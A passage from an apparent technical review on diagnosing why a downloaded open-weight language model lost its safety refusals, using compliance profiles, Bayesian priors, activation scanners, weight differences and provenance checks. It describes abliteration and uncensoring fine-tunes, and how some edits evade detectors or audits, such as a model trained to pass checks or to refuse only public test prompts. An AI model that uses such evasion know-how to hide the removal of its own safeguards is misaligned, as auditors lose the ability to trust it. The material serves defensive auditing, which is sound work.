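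*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, by Glen Messenger, gives results for individual models. The paper mainly tests a scanner that measures activations, but Messenger also sent 20 JailbreakBench requests, covering nine kinds of harm, to each of 14 models. Messenger classified each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance by checking its first 250 characters against a list of phrases. The last column of the table gives approximate Wilson intervals for 20 requests.

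| Model | Kind | Compliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Ordinary chat model | 5% | 1–24% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Ordinary chat model | 15% | 5–36% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary chat model | 30% | 15–52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary chat model | 38% | 20–59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary chat model | 57% | 36–76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Ordinary chat model | 57% | 36–76% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Ordinary chat model | 95% | 76–99% |
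| Llama-3.1-8B | Abliterated | 93% | 73–98% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Abliterated | 100% | 84–100% |
| Dolphin 2.9.4 | Uncensoring fine-tune | 82% | 61–93% |
| Dolphin 2.9 | Uncensoring fine-tune | 95% | 76–99% |
| DarkIdol 1.2 | Uncensoring fine-tune | 97% | 80–100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pretrained | 75% | 53–89% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Pretrained | 88% | 67–96% |

Some of the scores aren't multiples of 5%, so partial answers apparently earned half a point. DarkIdol, for example, complied with 19 of the 20 requests and scored 97%.

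A high compliance rate alone doesn't show that a model has lost refusals. A compliance cut-off of 65% separates all seven modified or pretrained models from six of the seven ordinary chat models. The exception, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, had a 95% compliance rate as its developer released it. The two pretrained models hadn't lost any refusals either, and their scores may be too high, because a phrase list can count any reply without a refusal phrase as compliance, even if the reply only continues the text.

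The choice of grader matters less for this question than for the finer ones. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) compared two safety classifiers from different companies on 59 models. The verdict from one was based on refusals and the verdict from the other on harmful content, yet they agreed on 55 models. In three of the four disagreements, the model answered the requests but wrote nothing that the second classifier flagged as harmful.

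### Whether someone removed them on purpose

Dombrowski and colleagues provide the best available test of this question because they applied both deliberate and accidental changes to copies of the same parent models. The table counts the copies that complied with at least 90% of the questions about biological weapons.

| Change to the parent | Copies | Complied with at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 9 | 7 |
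| Training on 51 harmful examples | 11 | 3 |
| Training on harmless examples | 22 | 6 |

Near-total compliance, meaning at least 90%, was equally common after harmful and harmless training, at 27% of copies in both cases. It depended on the parent model. All nine fine-tuned copies of three Qwen models, the ones with 7, 32 and 72 billion weights, reached 90%, while none of the 24 fine-tuned copies of the other eight parents did.

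In 22 comparisons between copies of the same parent model, the copy trained on harmful examples complied more than the one trained on harmless examples 14 times, less 6 times and equally twice. A tester who always assumed the more compliant copy was deliberately weakened would therefore do only a little better than guessing, and a buyer normally has only one copy to judge.

Ablation was easier to recognise. For all nine parents that had an ablated copy, it was the most compliant of the altered copies. But the team chose its edits carefully, and only 11 of the 42 edited models in Young's study refused fewer than 10% of requests. Compliance close to 100% therefore favours deliberate editing over the other explanations, but lower compliance is weak evidence about intent. The accidents in this experiment were also probably harsher than most real ones, so the overlap between deliberate and accidental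 training may be smaller among published models, though nobody has measured it there.

### Which method they used

In Messenger's results, the two abliterated models complied at 93% and 100%, and the three uncensoring fine-tunes at 82% to 97%. Twenty requests per model are too few to distinguish these groups. The intervals of all eight models that scored 75% or more, including the pretrained ones and the ordinary Mistral, contain the range from 84% to 89%, so all eight could share the same true rate. The widest gap among them, 20 answers against 15, would arise by chance about 5% of the time between two models with equal true rates, and one such gap among 28 possible pairs is unsurprising.

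More requests would narrow the intervals. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 93% and 97%, a tester would need roughly 460 requests for each model. But a difference between two models wouldn't show that they were made by different methods, because models made by the same method also vary. Young used 972 requests per model, and abliterated copies of a single parent still refused from 14% to 74% of them.

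Averages over several models don't identify the cause either. Lin and colleagues tested 12 uncensored models made by each of four methods, along with the models they came from. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each group answered.

| Method | Modified models | Models they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 77.6 | 20.6 |
| Abliteration | 68.0 | 12.5 |
| Merging | 65.8 | 62.5 |
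| Compression | 68.1 | 71.9 |

Here the fine-tuned models complied more than the abliterated ones, the reverse of what Dombrowski and colleagues found. The abliterated models started from stricter parent models, which seems to explain much of the reversal. Compliance rose by almost the same amount in both groups, 57 percentage points in the fine-tuned group and 56 in the abliterated group.

The grading may also have undercounted the abliterated models' answers. Lin and colleagues counted a reply as an answer only if it contained none of 227 refusal phrases. In Young's study, phrase matching gave much higher refusal rates than WildGuard did for the abliterated models.

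Even if the gap of nearly 10 points between Lin's averages were real and permanent, it would be of limited use for judging a single model. Sokhansanj's modified models had a standard deviation of 11.4 points. If both groups were normally distributed with that spread, a cut-off halfway between the averages would identify the right method about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time for guessing.

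### How prior knowledge changes the answer

A tester who has seen the profile still needs to consider how common each cause was among the models that might have turned up. Bayes' rule combines the two:

$$P(c \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid c)\,P(c)}{\sum_k P(e \mid k)\,P(k)}$$

Here $c$ is a cause and $e$ is the evidence, in this case the refusal profile. The prior, $P(c)$, is the probability of the cause before the test, and $P(e \mid c)$ is the probability that the cause would produce such a profile. The sum covers all the causes under consideration.

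Suppose a model gives plain answers in every category of harm. Using invented numbers, say that an abliterated model and an uncensoring fine-tune each have a 0.6 chance of producing that profile, and an accidentally weakened model has a 0.05 chance.

| | Abliteration | Uncensoring fine-tune | Accidental erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of this profile | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Equal priors | 33% | 33% | 33% |
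| After the test | 48% | 48% | 4% |
| Priors that favour an accident | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| After the test | 29% | 29% | 43% |

The evidence is the same in both cases, but the first tester concludes that the removal was almost certainly deliberate, while the second thinks an accident is the most likely single cause. Even so, the evidence raised the second tester's probability of a deliberate removal from 10% to 57%. Neither tester has learned anything about the method, because the profile is equally likely under abliteration and uncensoring and so doesn't change what they already believed about the relative frequency of the two.

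The priors depend mainly on where the buyer found the model. Someone who searches a download site for "uncensored" will find very few accidentally weakened models. According to 10a Labs, one abliteration tool accounted for 54% of new original uncensored models in early 2026. A buyer who picks one of those models at random should therefore consider abliteration at least slightly more likely than not before testing it. With the invented chances above, the test would change that estimate only by a small correction for accidental weakening.

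The clinic's model comes from a different population, since the clinic picked it from a list of models for writing medical letters. Few people who publish such models want to remove refusals, so the clinic has good reason to start near the second set of priors. But it shouldn't set the prior for deliberate removal to zero, because an uploader may describe a model misleadingly, or may have started from an uncensored model because it refused fewer medical questions.

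The result also depends on the assumed 0.05 chance that an accident produces near-total compliance, which nobody has measured for published models. The counts from Dombrowski and colleagues give a rough alternative, although they cover only questions about biological weapons and include answers with disclaimers. In their experiment, 78% of ablated copies, 27% of copies trained on harmful examples and 27% of copies trained on harmless ones reached 90% compliance. With equal priors, these rates give a probability of 59% for abliteration and about 21% for each of the other causes. With the priors that favour an accident, the probability of an accident is still 82% after the test. If accidents are as severe as in that experiment, near-total compliance is only weak evidence against one.

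The calculation can also include other parts of the profile. Suppose the same model still refuses as many harmless look-alikes as its parent, and that among models that answer everything harmful, this happens in 2% of abliterated ones and 10% of the rest (again, invented figures). With equal priors, the two observations together give about 16% for abliteration, 78% for an uncensoring fine-tune and 6% for an accident. The second observation is therefore quite informative about the method, but most models won't show it.

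The tester should multiply in a new observation this way only if it adds separate evidence. A model that answers nearly everything must refuse at similar rates across categories, so counting that similarity as a further sign of deliberate removal would use the same evidence twice.

### What can mislead the tester

A permissive parent model is the easiest confounder to deal with. If the clinic had adapted Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, its model might comply with 95% of harmful requests even if the training on letters changed nothing. A tester who assumed that the parent refused about as often as a typical model would conclude that almost all refusals had been lost and suspect deliberate removal. Testing the parent in the same way prevents this mistake, provided the uploader names the right parent.

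Some models' refusal profiles have more than one cause, which the calculation above doesn't account for. If someone ablates a model and the clinic then trains it on letters, the ablation removes the refusals and the training gives the replies their medical style. The tester might notice that style, find few refusals and conclude that the clinic's training had severely weakened the model by accident. The tester would be right that the clinic had trained the model, but wrong about why the refusals disappeared. Several of the abliterated models in Sokhansanj's test had also been fine-tuned further, so this combination isn't rare.

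Merges with an uncensored model can produce almost any compliance rate. Konstanta-7B, a merge that Lin and colleagues tested, combines a model that answered 85% of harmful requests with one that answered 47%, and it answered 58%. A buyer who knew only about the second parent would see a rise of 11 points, or 6 more answers out of 55. That could easily be chance, and would look at most like mild erosion. 10a Labs counted 547 merges in its collection, but it would probably have missed a merge whose page didn't mention uncensoring, unless it came from one of the 15 prolific accounts that 10a Labs searched in full.

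Weak edits and severe accidental weakening can both cause a partial loss of refusals, as happened with Young's edits and Guo and colleagues' fine-tuned models. A buyer who finds such a loss therefore has little reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

Faulty test conditions can make a model look modified in ways it isn't. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* had to discard results because of an outdated chat template and mismatched compression, and the same faults could distort a refusal profile. An uploader could also train a model to refuse the requests in public test sets while complying with new ones, as Messenger points out. A tester who writes new requests might notice this, because the model would refuse the public ones much more often than equally harmful new ones.

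A model can also pass routine refusal checks when its refusals have been removed in only one domain, as *Cleave* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) showed. A buyer should therefore test the model with many requests from the field where it will be used, even if its overall refusal rate looks normal.

### Errors in the labels

To measure how accurately a refusal profile identifies the cause of a model's changed refusals, a researcher needs models for which that cause is known. Researchers usually rely on the uploader's description, which is often wrong or incomplete.

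Hurtado collected public models and ran those that one workstation could handle. Of 71 models labelled as having had their refusals removed, 14 (20%, 95% interval about 12% to 30%) still refused. Some labels may have been false, and some edits may have failed. Hurtado left these 14 out of the evaluation, which makes sense for testing whether a scanner can recognise successful removal. But a buyer can't leave them out, because failed and successful edits have the same label.

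If a researcher kept such models and scored a classifier against their labels, a classifier that classified every model's behaviour correctly would disagree with a fifth of the labels and appear to make mistakes. A classifier trained on those labels could also learn that frequent refusals are normal for abliterated models. This is true of weakly edited models, but models that nobody edited are not evidence for it.

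A label can correctly describe the purpose of a change without specifying the method. The only two abliterated models in Messenger's test came from different procedures, so they shouldn't be treated as repeated examples of one method. The uploader of the Gemma copy reported that the standard edit didn't give the same results on that architecture and used a different one. DarkIdol is an uncensored fine-tune, but its maker hasn't published the training procedure, so Messenger could only suggest several kinds of training that would fit the measurements.

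Researchers also disagree about what "uncensored" includes. Lin and colleagues put two official chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 and v0.3, on their list of uncensored models. The two rank second and third on that list by downloads, with over 22 million combined. Messenger used v0.3 as an example of an ordinary chat model. Both choices are defensible, since v0.3 has had ordinary instruction training and rarely refuses. But a classifier trained on one study's labels would score badly on the other's, even if it identified the model's behaviour correctly.

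Search terms are a poor substitute for checked labels. Lin and colleagues tried labelling a model as uncensored whenever its page contained one of their search terms. This matched their reference labels for 74% of 2,436 models, half of which were uncensored. The reference labels came from descriptions, tags and a directory of models, so the 74% measures agreement between two ways of reading what people wrote about the models, not how well the search terms predict refusals.

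### Published tests

Nobody appears to have published a test that uses only a model's answers to determine whether it was abliterated, uncensored or accidentally weakened, so there is no accuracy figure to report. Several tests address related questions.

*One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes a few methods that identify a model rather than what happened to it. LLMmap, by Pasquini and colleagues, trains a classifier on replies to knowledge questions, safety-related requests and prompts that mix languages. A method by Gao and colleagues sends the same requests to a reference model and to a model behind an online service, then tests whether the two sets of replies could come from the same distribution. ProFLingo, by Jin and colleagues, uses specially designed questions to test whether one model derives from another, but designing them requires more access than a buyer of an online service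 would have.

A test of ancestry might identify a model's parent, which a tester needs to know to calculate how many refusals the model has lost. Comparing distributions could show that a model presented as an unmodified release has been modified. Neither result would identify the cause, because an ablated copy and a fine-tuned copy both derive from the parent and differ from it.

*CANARY* (2026) more directly addresses what a model's training data contained. It compares models fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, on a harmless switch to a legal persona, and on random text. The table shows the highest percentage of harmful replies on 30 test prompts for different shares of such material in the training data, measured with a technique that amplifies the signal.

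| Training material | 7.5% of data | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 13.3 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| Harmless legal persona | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The answers distinguished harmful from harmless training only when harmful material made up at least 7.5% of the data. The differences also rest on few replies. The 13.3% rate is 4 of 30 replies, and a model that gives no harmful reply to 30 prompts could still have a true rate of about 11%. The experiment concerns bad advice rather than refusals, so it doesn't contradict the results for Dombrowski's copies, in which harmful and harmless training weakened refusals about equally. It suggests that the content of a model's answers may reveal more about its training data than how often it refuses.

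Hurtado's test comes closest to diagnosing the cause directly, but it examines a model's weights and activations instead of its answers. It also groups abliterated models with uncensoring fine-tunes and separates both from harmless modifications, so it can identify deliberate removal of refusals but not the method used.

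## What weights, activations and documentation add

Anyone who downloads a model gets its weights as well as its answers, and usually the uploader's description of it. They can check the weights for traces of an edit or further training. They can also record the model's activations while it reads a request, which may show whether it still has the signal that made the model it was made from refuse.

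### Scanning the activations

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* describes Messenger's scanner, which checks a model in 10 to 40 seconds on a data-centre GPU, without the model having to write any answers. The scanner uses pairs of prompts that share most of their words but differ in harm. In one pair, the user asks how to build either an explosive device or a birdhouse at home. It has 16 pairs for each of three subjects: harmful content, attempts to override a model's instructions, and tasks a model should refuse.

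For each subject, the scanner records the activations at the last token of every prompt. It averages the harmful and harmless groups separately and takes the difference between the averages as a direction. It then measures how far apart the groups lie along that direction:

$$s = \frac{\mu_h - \mu_b}{\sqrt{(\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_b^2)/2}}$$

Here $\mu_h$ and $\mu_b$ are the average positions of the harmful and harmless prompts, and $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_b$ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 9 and 1 and both standard deviations are 2, the separation is 4 standard deviations and the groups hardly overlap. The scanner tries layers between 40% and 80% of the way through the model and keeps the one with the largest separation.

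The basic test doesn't need the parent model. A separation above 3.5 is a pass, 2 to 3.5 is a warning, and anything lower is critical. A second test compares the model with its parent, or with a similar model if the parent isn't suitable. The model passes if the two models' directions have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and their separations differ by less than 20%.

From 14 models, Messenger derived four classes of change. The table gives the separations for harmful content.

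| Class | Examples | Separation | Similarity to the reference model's direction | Messenger's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | Two pretrained Llamas, two Dolphins | 0.5–1.4 | 0.38 for one Dolphin | Both tests catch it |
| Standard abliteration | Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3 (parent 5.7) | 0.55, lowest layer 0.30 | Both tests catch it |
| Abliteration that turns the direction | Gemma-2-9B | 4.5 (parent 4.7) | 0.83, lowest layer 0.70 | Only the second test catches it |
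| Fine-tuning that leaves the activations alone | DarkIdol | 5.5 (parent 5.7) | "Preserved", with no figure | Neither test catches it |

The abliterated Gemma and DarkIdol both passed the basic test, although they complied with nearly every harmful request.

### Why two abliterated models looked different

The two copies came from different edits, and the Gemma edit changed the refusal direction much less. Averaged over the layers, the refusal direction's similarity to the parent model's was 0.45 for the abliterated Llama and 0.84 for the Gemma copy.

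The scanner also looks for a new direction in each model, so it measures whether harmful and harmless prompts can be separated at all. They can be, even if the model no longer uses its parent's refusal direction. The abliterated Gemma's separation was almost the same as its parent's at every layer, so trying more layers wouldn't have helped.

Even the second test doesn't clearly catch the Gemma copy. At the layer where the parent model's separation was greatest, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation had fallen by 15%, both within the scanner's limits. Messenger counts the copy as failing because the similarity dropped below 0.8 at other layers.

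### Why DarkIdol escaped both tests

DarkIdol's separation stayed between 4.0 and 5.5 at every layer from 20% to 90% of the way through the model. Messenger suggests that DarkIdol's training may have changed only the last layers, or taught the model to suppress refusal words as it writes, but doesn't verify either explanation.

Zhao and colleagues' results suggest a simpler explanation. They found that models fine-tuned to comply kept almost all of their internal signal that a request was harmful. If the scanner mostly detects that signal, a fine-tuned model could pass no matter how little it refuses.

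Messenger's result for the pretrained Gemma-2-9B also supports this. Its separation was 5.3, higher than the official chat model's 4.7, although nobody had trained it to refuse. Pre-training alone must have taught it to distinguish requests about explosives from requests about birdhouses. A high separation is therefore poor evidence that a model still refuses. Only some pretrained models have low separations, so the first class is also less uniform than it appears in the table.

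None of the 14 models had lost its refusals by accident. According to Guo and colleagues, a model whose refusals erode accidentally still detects harmful requests but no longer refuses them. If so, such models would often resemble DarkIdol, and the scanner probably can't distinguish them from uncensoring fine-tunes.

### How reliable the scan is

Messenger tested the cut-offs by setting them from 13 models, classifying the 14th, and repeating this for each model. This gave the expected level of concern for 10 of the 14 models, or 71%, with a 95% interval of about 45% to 88%. Two of the four errors were the abliterated Gemma and DarkIdol. The other two are debatable. The scanner rated the ordinary but very compliant Mistral as critical, and it rated the abliterated Llama as critical when Messenger's label called for a warning. The 71% measures how well the scanner assigns levels of concern,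 not how well it identifies causes.

The individual separations are imprecise because each is estimated from only 16 pairs of prompts. When Messenger resampled the pairs, the typical 95% interval was 3.4 standard deviations wide. The abliterated Llama's interval ran from 1.8 to 5.3, which covers all three levels. For three of the 14 models, the original estimate fell outside its interval.

Hurtado later tried the scanner on a larger set of public models, using cut-offs set on other model families. The basic test flagged only 35% of the models that had lost their refusals, with a false-alarm rate of 6%. The comparison with the parent model flagged 42%, with a false-alarm rate of 20%.

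Hurtado's own audit does better partly because it measures the activations along the parent's refusal direction. It calculates the gap between harmful and harmless prompts in both models and divides one by the other:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{gap in the model}}{\text{gap in its parent}}$$

The ratio is near 1 if the refusal signal is intact and near 0 if it is gone. On its own, the ratio detected 83% of the altered models in held-out families, but with 27% false alarms. It can miss edits that remove several directions. It can also miss changes in reasoning models, which may decide whether to refuse only after they start reasoning.

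### Comparing the weights with the parent's

Subtracting the parent model's weights from the model's own leaves only what someone changed. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports that this subtraction allowed perfect detection of hidden behaviours in five test models. Without it, detection was still perfect for two of them but no better than chance for another.

A buyer can first check which parts of the model changed. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 E4B*, a report from an open-source forensics project, compares 23 altered versions of a small Google model with their parent. The parent has up to 719 weight arrays, depending on how the uploader saved the file. The table groups some of the versions by how they were changed and shows their compliance on 400 HarmBench requests.

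| Change | Versions | Arrays changed | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (parent) | – | 0 | 31% |
| Abliteration of one or two kinds of matrix | 12 | 21–84 | 73–99% |
| Similar edit, aimed at hedging | 1 | 40 | 34% |
| Fine-tuning on another model's output | 2 | 294 | 35% and 40% |
| Abliteration, then role-play training | 1 | 294 | 96% |
| Very broad changes | 2 | 381 | 31% and 72% |

The parent's 31% is mostly due to 100 requests about copyright, all of which it answered.

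A change to a few dozen arrays suggests a targeted edit, while a change to the same seven kinds of matrix in every layer suggests training. But the list of changed arrays doesn't show the purpose of a change or the model's whole history. The edit aimed at hedging changed the same two kinds of matrix as nine of the abliterations but left most refusals in place. The role-play model was abliterated and then trained further. Exactly the same arrays changed in it as in the ordinary fine-tunes, because the later training also changed the arrays that the abliteration had edited.

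The size of the change matters too. The two versions in the last row differ from the parent in the same 381 arrays, but the average change was 7.5 times larger in the one that lost refusals. The other complied with as many requests as the parent, although its uploader claimed it descended from an uncensored model.

### Changes along one direction

The second mark of standard ablation is that everything it removes from a matrix lies along the refusal direction. In the two-number example from the section on ablation, that direction was (0.6, 0.8). If a matrix has the columns (2, 1) and (1, 3), the edit subtracts (1.2, 1.6) from the first and (1.8, 2.4) from the second, both of which are multiples of (0.6, 0.8).

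To measure this, Hurtado splits the change in each matrix into separate directions, from strongest to weakest, and calculates the strongest one's share:

$$E_1 = \frac{d_1^2}{\sum_i d_i^2}$$

Here $d_i$ is the size of the change along direction $i$. If the sizes are 3, 2 and 1, the share is 9/14, or 64%. A plain ablation gives a share close to 100%.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also concentrate its change to the weights in a few directions. LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, limits the change to a fixed number of directions, often a few dozen or fewer, and most of the change may lie along one of them. Full fine-tuning has no such limit but can still concentrate the change. In *Behemoth* (2026), full fine-tuning of a small model to make a single edit to its knowledge put 95% of the change into fewer than 40 of 256 possible directions. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune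 Weights* (2026) reports that all fine-tunes of one model amplify the same directions, which are already present in the original model. Two fine-tunes with different purposes can therefore change the weights in similar ways.

In Hurtado's tests, a share of at least 50% identified 90% of the models that had lost their refusals, but also flagged 22% of harmless edits. Six fully fine-tuned Qwen models had high shares as they became uncensored, so a high share doesn't distinguish ablation from an uncensoring fine-tune. An abliterated model that Hurtado retrained to refuse had a share of 100%, even though it refused every test request. Another edit also had a share of 100%, but it removed the wrong direction and the model kept refusing.

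Combining the share with the activation ratio works better than either alone. The combined score ranks a model without refusals (57 tested) as more suspicious than a harmlessly edited one (37 tested) 95% of the time. In held-out model families, it detected 90% of the altered models, with 11% false alarms. Merges were the most likely to cause a false alarm (2 of 9, compared with 3 of 26 ordinary fine-tunes).

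The score is good evidence of deliberate removal but not of the method used. It is less certain for accidental weakening, because Hurtado chose the harmless edits by their makers' purpose and doesn't report how many had unintentionally lost refusals.

Any fine-tuning moves the weights, so a fairer test for an accident would compare the model with a harmless fine-tune of the same parent. *SilentCall* (2026) makes this comparison for models with hidden triggers, using a second model trained with the same method on the same data, minus the poisoned half. The poisoned models' weights had moved further from the parent's. Someone judging a downloaded model rarely has the training data needed for such a comparison, although another public fine-tune of the same parent might be a rough substitute.

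### Checking the parent

These comparisons all depend on having the right parent. If the named parent is itself an altered copy, both of Hurtado's signals can look normal. Using the wrong parent by accident does less harm. When Hurtado compared an abliterated chat model with the pretrained version instead of its actual parent, the strongest direction's share fell from 100% to 77%, still high enough to flag the model. Buyers should get the parent from its original developer and, where possible, check the file against a signed hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Hurtado also showed that someone who controls a model can train it to pass the audit, so a pass doesn't rule out tampering.

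Hugging Face has a field for the parent's name, but it is optional and nobody verifies it. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) report in *modelDNA* that more than 60% of the site's models have no parent listed. Their tool samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model's weights and searches a database for relatives. The full weights of a model with 7 billion weights take up 15 gigabytes. The tool can also look for the parents of a merge, because averaging two models' weights averages their samples in the same proportions.

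*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) uses only the weights to test whether two models share ancestry. On small models, its score perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and compressed descendants from unrelated models and from models that had only learned to imitate the original's answers. It also correctly identified three relatives and seven non-relatives among ten public Llama-2 models. The test can confirm a named parent, but it would count both an abliterated copy and an accidentally weakened one as descendants.

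Xu and Sheng's *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a model's family from its refusal-related activations. This fingerprint stayed stable through ordinary fine-tuning, merging and compression, but became less similar to the original model's after attacks on safety training. That difference could help distinguish deliberate removal of refusals from accidental loss, if the fingerprint also stays stable in ordinary fine-tunes that have lost many refusals.

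*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews ancestry tests and two other methods. Developers can put an identifying pattern, called a watermark, into a model's weights, but fine-tuning, merging or compression can make current watermarks undetectable. Cryptographic proof of training could show that a developer left out certain data, but it takes far too much computation for large models. The review also lists merges, models with several parents and deliberately hidden ancestry as unsolved problems for ancestry tests. *modelDNA* partly addresses merges and models with several parents.

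### What the documents can show

The uploader's documents can give the cause directly, which no measurement does, but only if they are honest and complete.

| Document | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Model card (the description on the download page) | The method, if the uploader describes it | Changes that the uploader left out or didn't know about |
| Named parent | Which model to test and compare | Whether the name is right, or whether an altered copy came in between |
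| Training data | Whether the examples include harmful answers, refusals or alarming but innocent requests | Whether the uploader also used other data |
| Uploader's other models | Whether the account usually removes refusals, adapts models or repackages them | Why someone changed this particular model |

Messenger found from the model cards that the two abliterated models came from different edits, which their names alone did not show.

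Figures on model cards are less useful. Abliterlitics remeasured the KL divergence that ten uploaders had reported. Nine results were 2.8 to 33 times lower than claimed, and one was 89 times higher. Different prompts and formulas probably explain much of the discrepancy, so a low figure on a card doesn't prove that an edit was careful.

Comparing files can also reveal relationships between models that their documentation omits. Two of the 23 Gemma versions had identical weights, and one uploader had credited the other. Another pair was almost identical, with no credit given. The identical versions complied with 397 and 394 of the 400 requests, so a difference of three answers is little evidence that two models differ.

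The parent model's developer may not be much help either. Casper and colleagues looked at documentation for ten widely downloaded families of language models released in 2025. They found no mention of methods for tracing the models, and only OpenAI's gpt-oss had a published test of how its safety held up under tampering. Developers may have done more than they documented.

### One model taken through the checks

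Suppose a hospital wants to use a downloaded model that writes discharge letters, and the uploader says it is a fine-tune of a well-known chat model. The hospital's checks run roughly from the easiest to the most specialised. The last two need full copies of both models and someone who can use the software, but they run quickly. Abliterlitics compared the weights of all 23 versions in 52 minutes.

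In the profiling step, the model gives plain answers to nearly all of 200 harmful requests. If it had refused most of them, the hospital could have stopped testing, unless it suspected a gap in the model's refusals of harmful medical requests. The model might have lost its refusals or never had any.

The parent model refuses 80% of the same requests, so this model did lose refusals. With the priors that favour an accident and the invented chances from the previous section, the probabilities are now 29% for abliteration (with or without later fine-tuning), 29% for an uncensoring fine-tune and 43% for an accident.

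The model card describes a set of anonymised letters, and the uploader's other models are all medical. If such documentation is three times as likely after an accident as after a deliberate removal, the probability of an accident rises to 69%. If the card had named an uncensored model as the parent, that alone would have explained most of the loss.

The same seven kinds of weight matrix have changed in every layer, so someone trained the model. A change to 30 matrices, each along one direction, would have suggested an edit without training and made the story about the letters hard to believe. Suppose the broad change has a 0.9 probability after either kind of training but only 0.3 after abliteration, since many abliterated models have no later training. The probability of abliteration then falls to 6%, but training can hide an earlier edit, so abliteration isn't ruled out.

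**Activations.** The gap along the parent's refusal direction is a tenth as large as in the parent. If the chance of so small a gap is 0.8 with abliteration, 0.1 with an uncensoring fine-tune and 0.05 with an accident, this result reverses much of the earlier shift. A gap about as large as the parent's would have made abliteration less likely but wouldn't have distinguished an accident from a fine-tune like DarkIdol.

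| After checking | Abliteration at some stage | Uncensoring fine-tune | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's profile | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| Documents | 15% | 15% | 69% |
| Weights | 6% | 17% | 77% |
| Activations | 45% | 17% | 38% |

Because the gap is small, the hospital has reason to return to the weights and compare the model with public abliterated copies of the parent. If the model was trained from one of those copies, subtracting the copy's weights from the model's should leave a smaller difference than subtracting the official parent's, and that difference should lack the part along the refusal direction. A clear match would show that someone had removed the refusals before the training on letters. The uploader may have chosen the copy because the official model refused to write about overdoses, or may not have known it had been edited. Either way, the hospital could ask the uploader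 to repeat the training from the official parent.

If none of the copies matches, abliteration and accidental weakening remain about equally likely. The hospital could then ask the uploader for the exact file the training started from and run the harmful requests on it.
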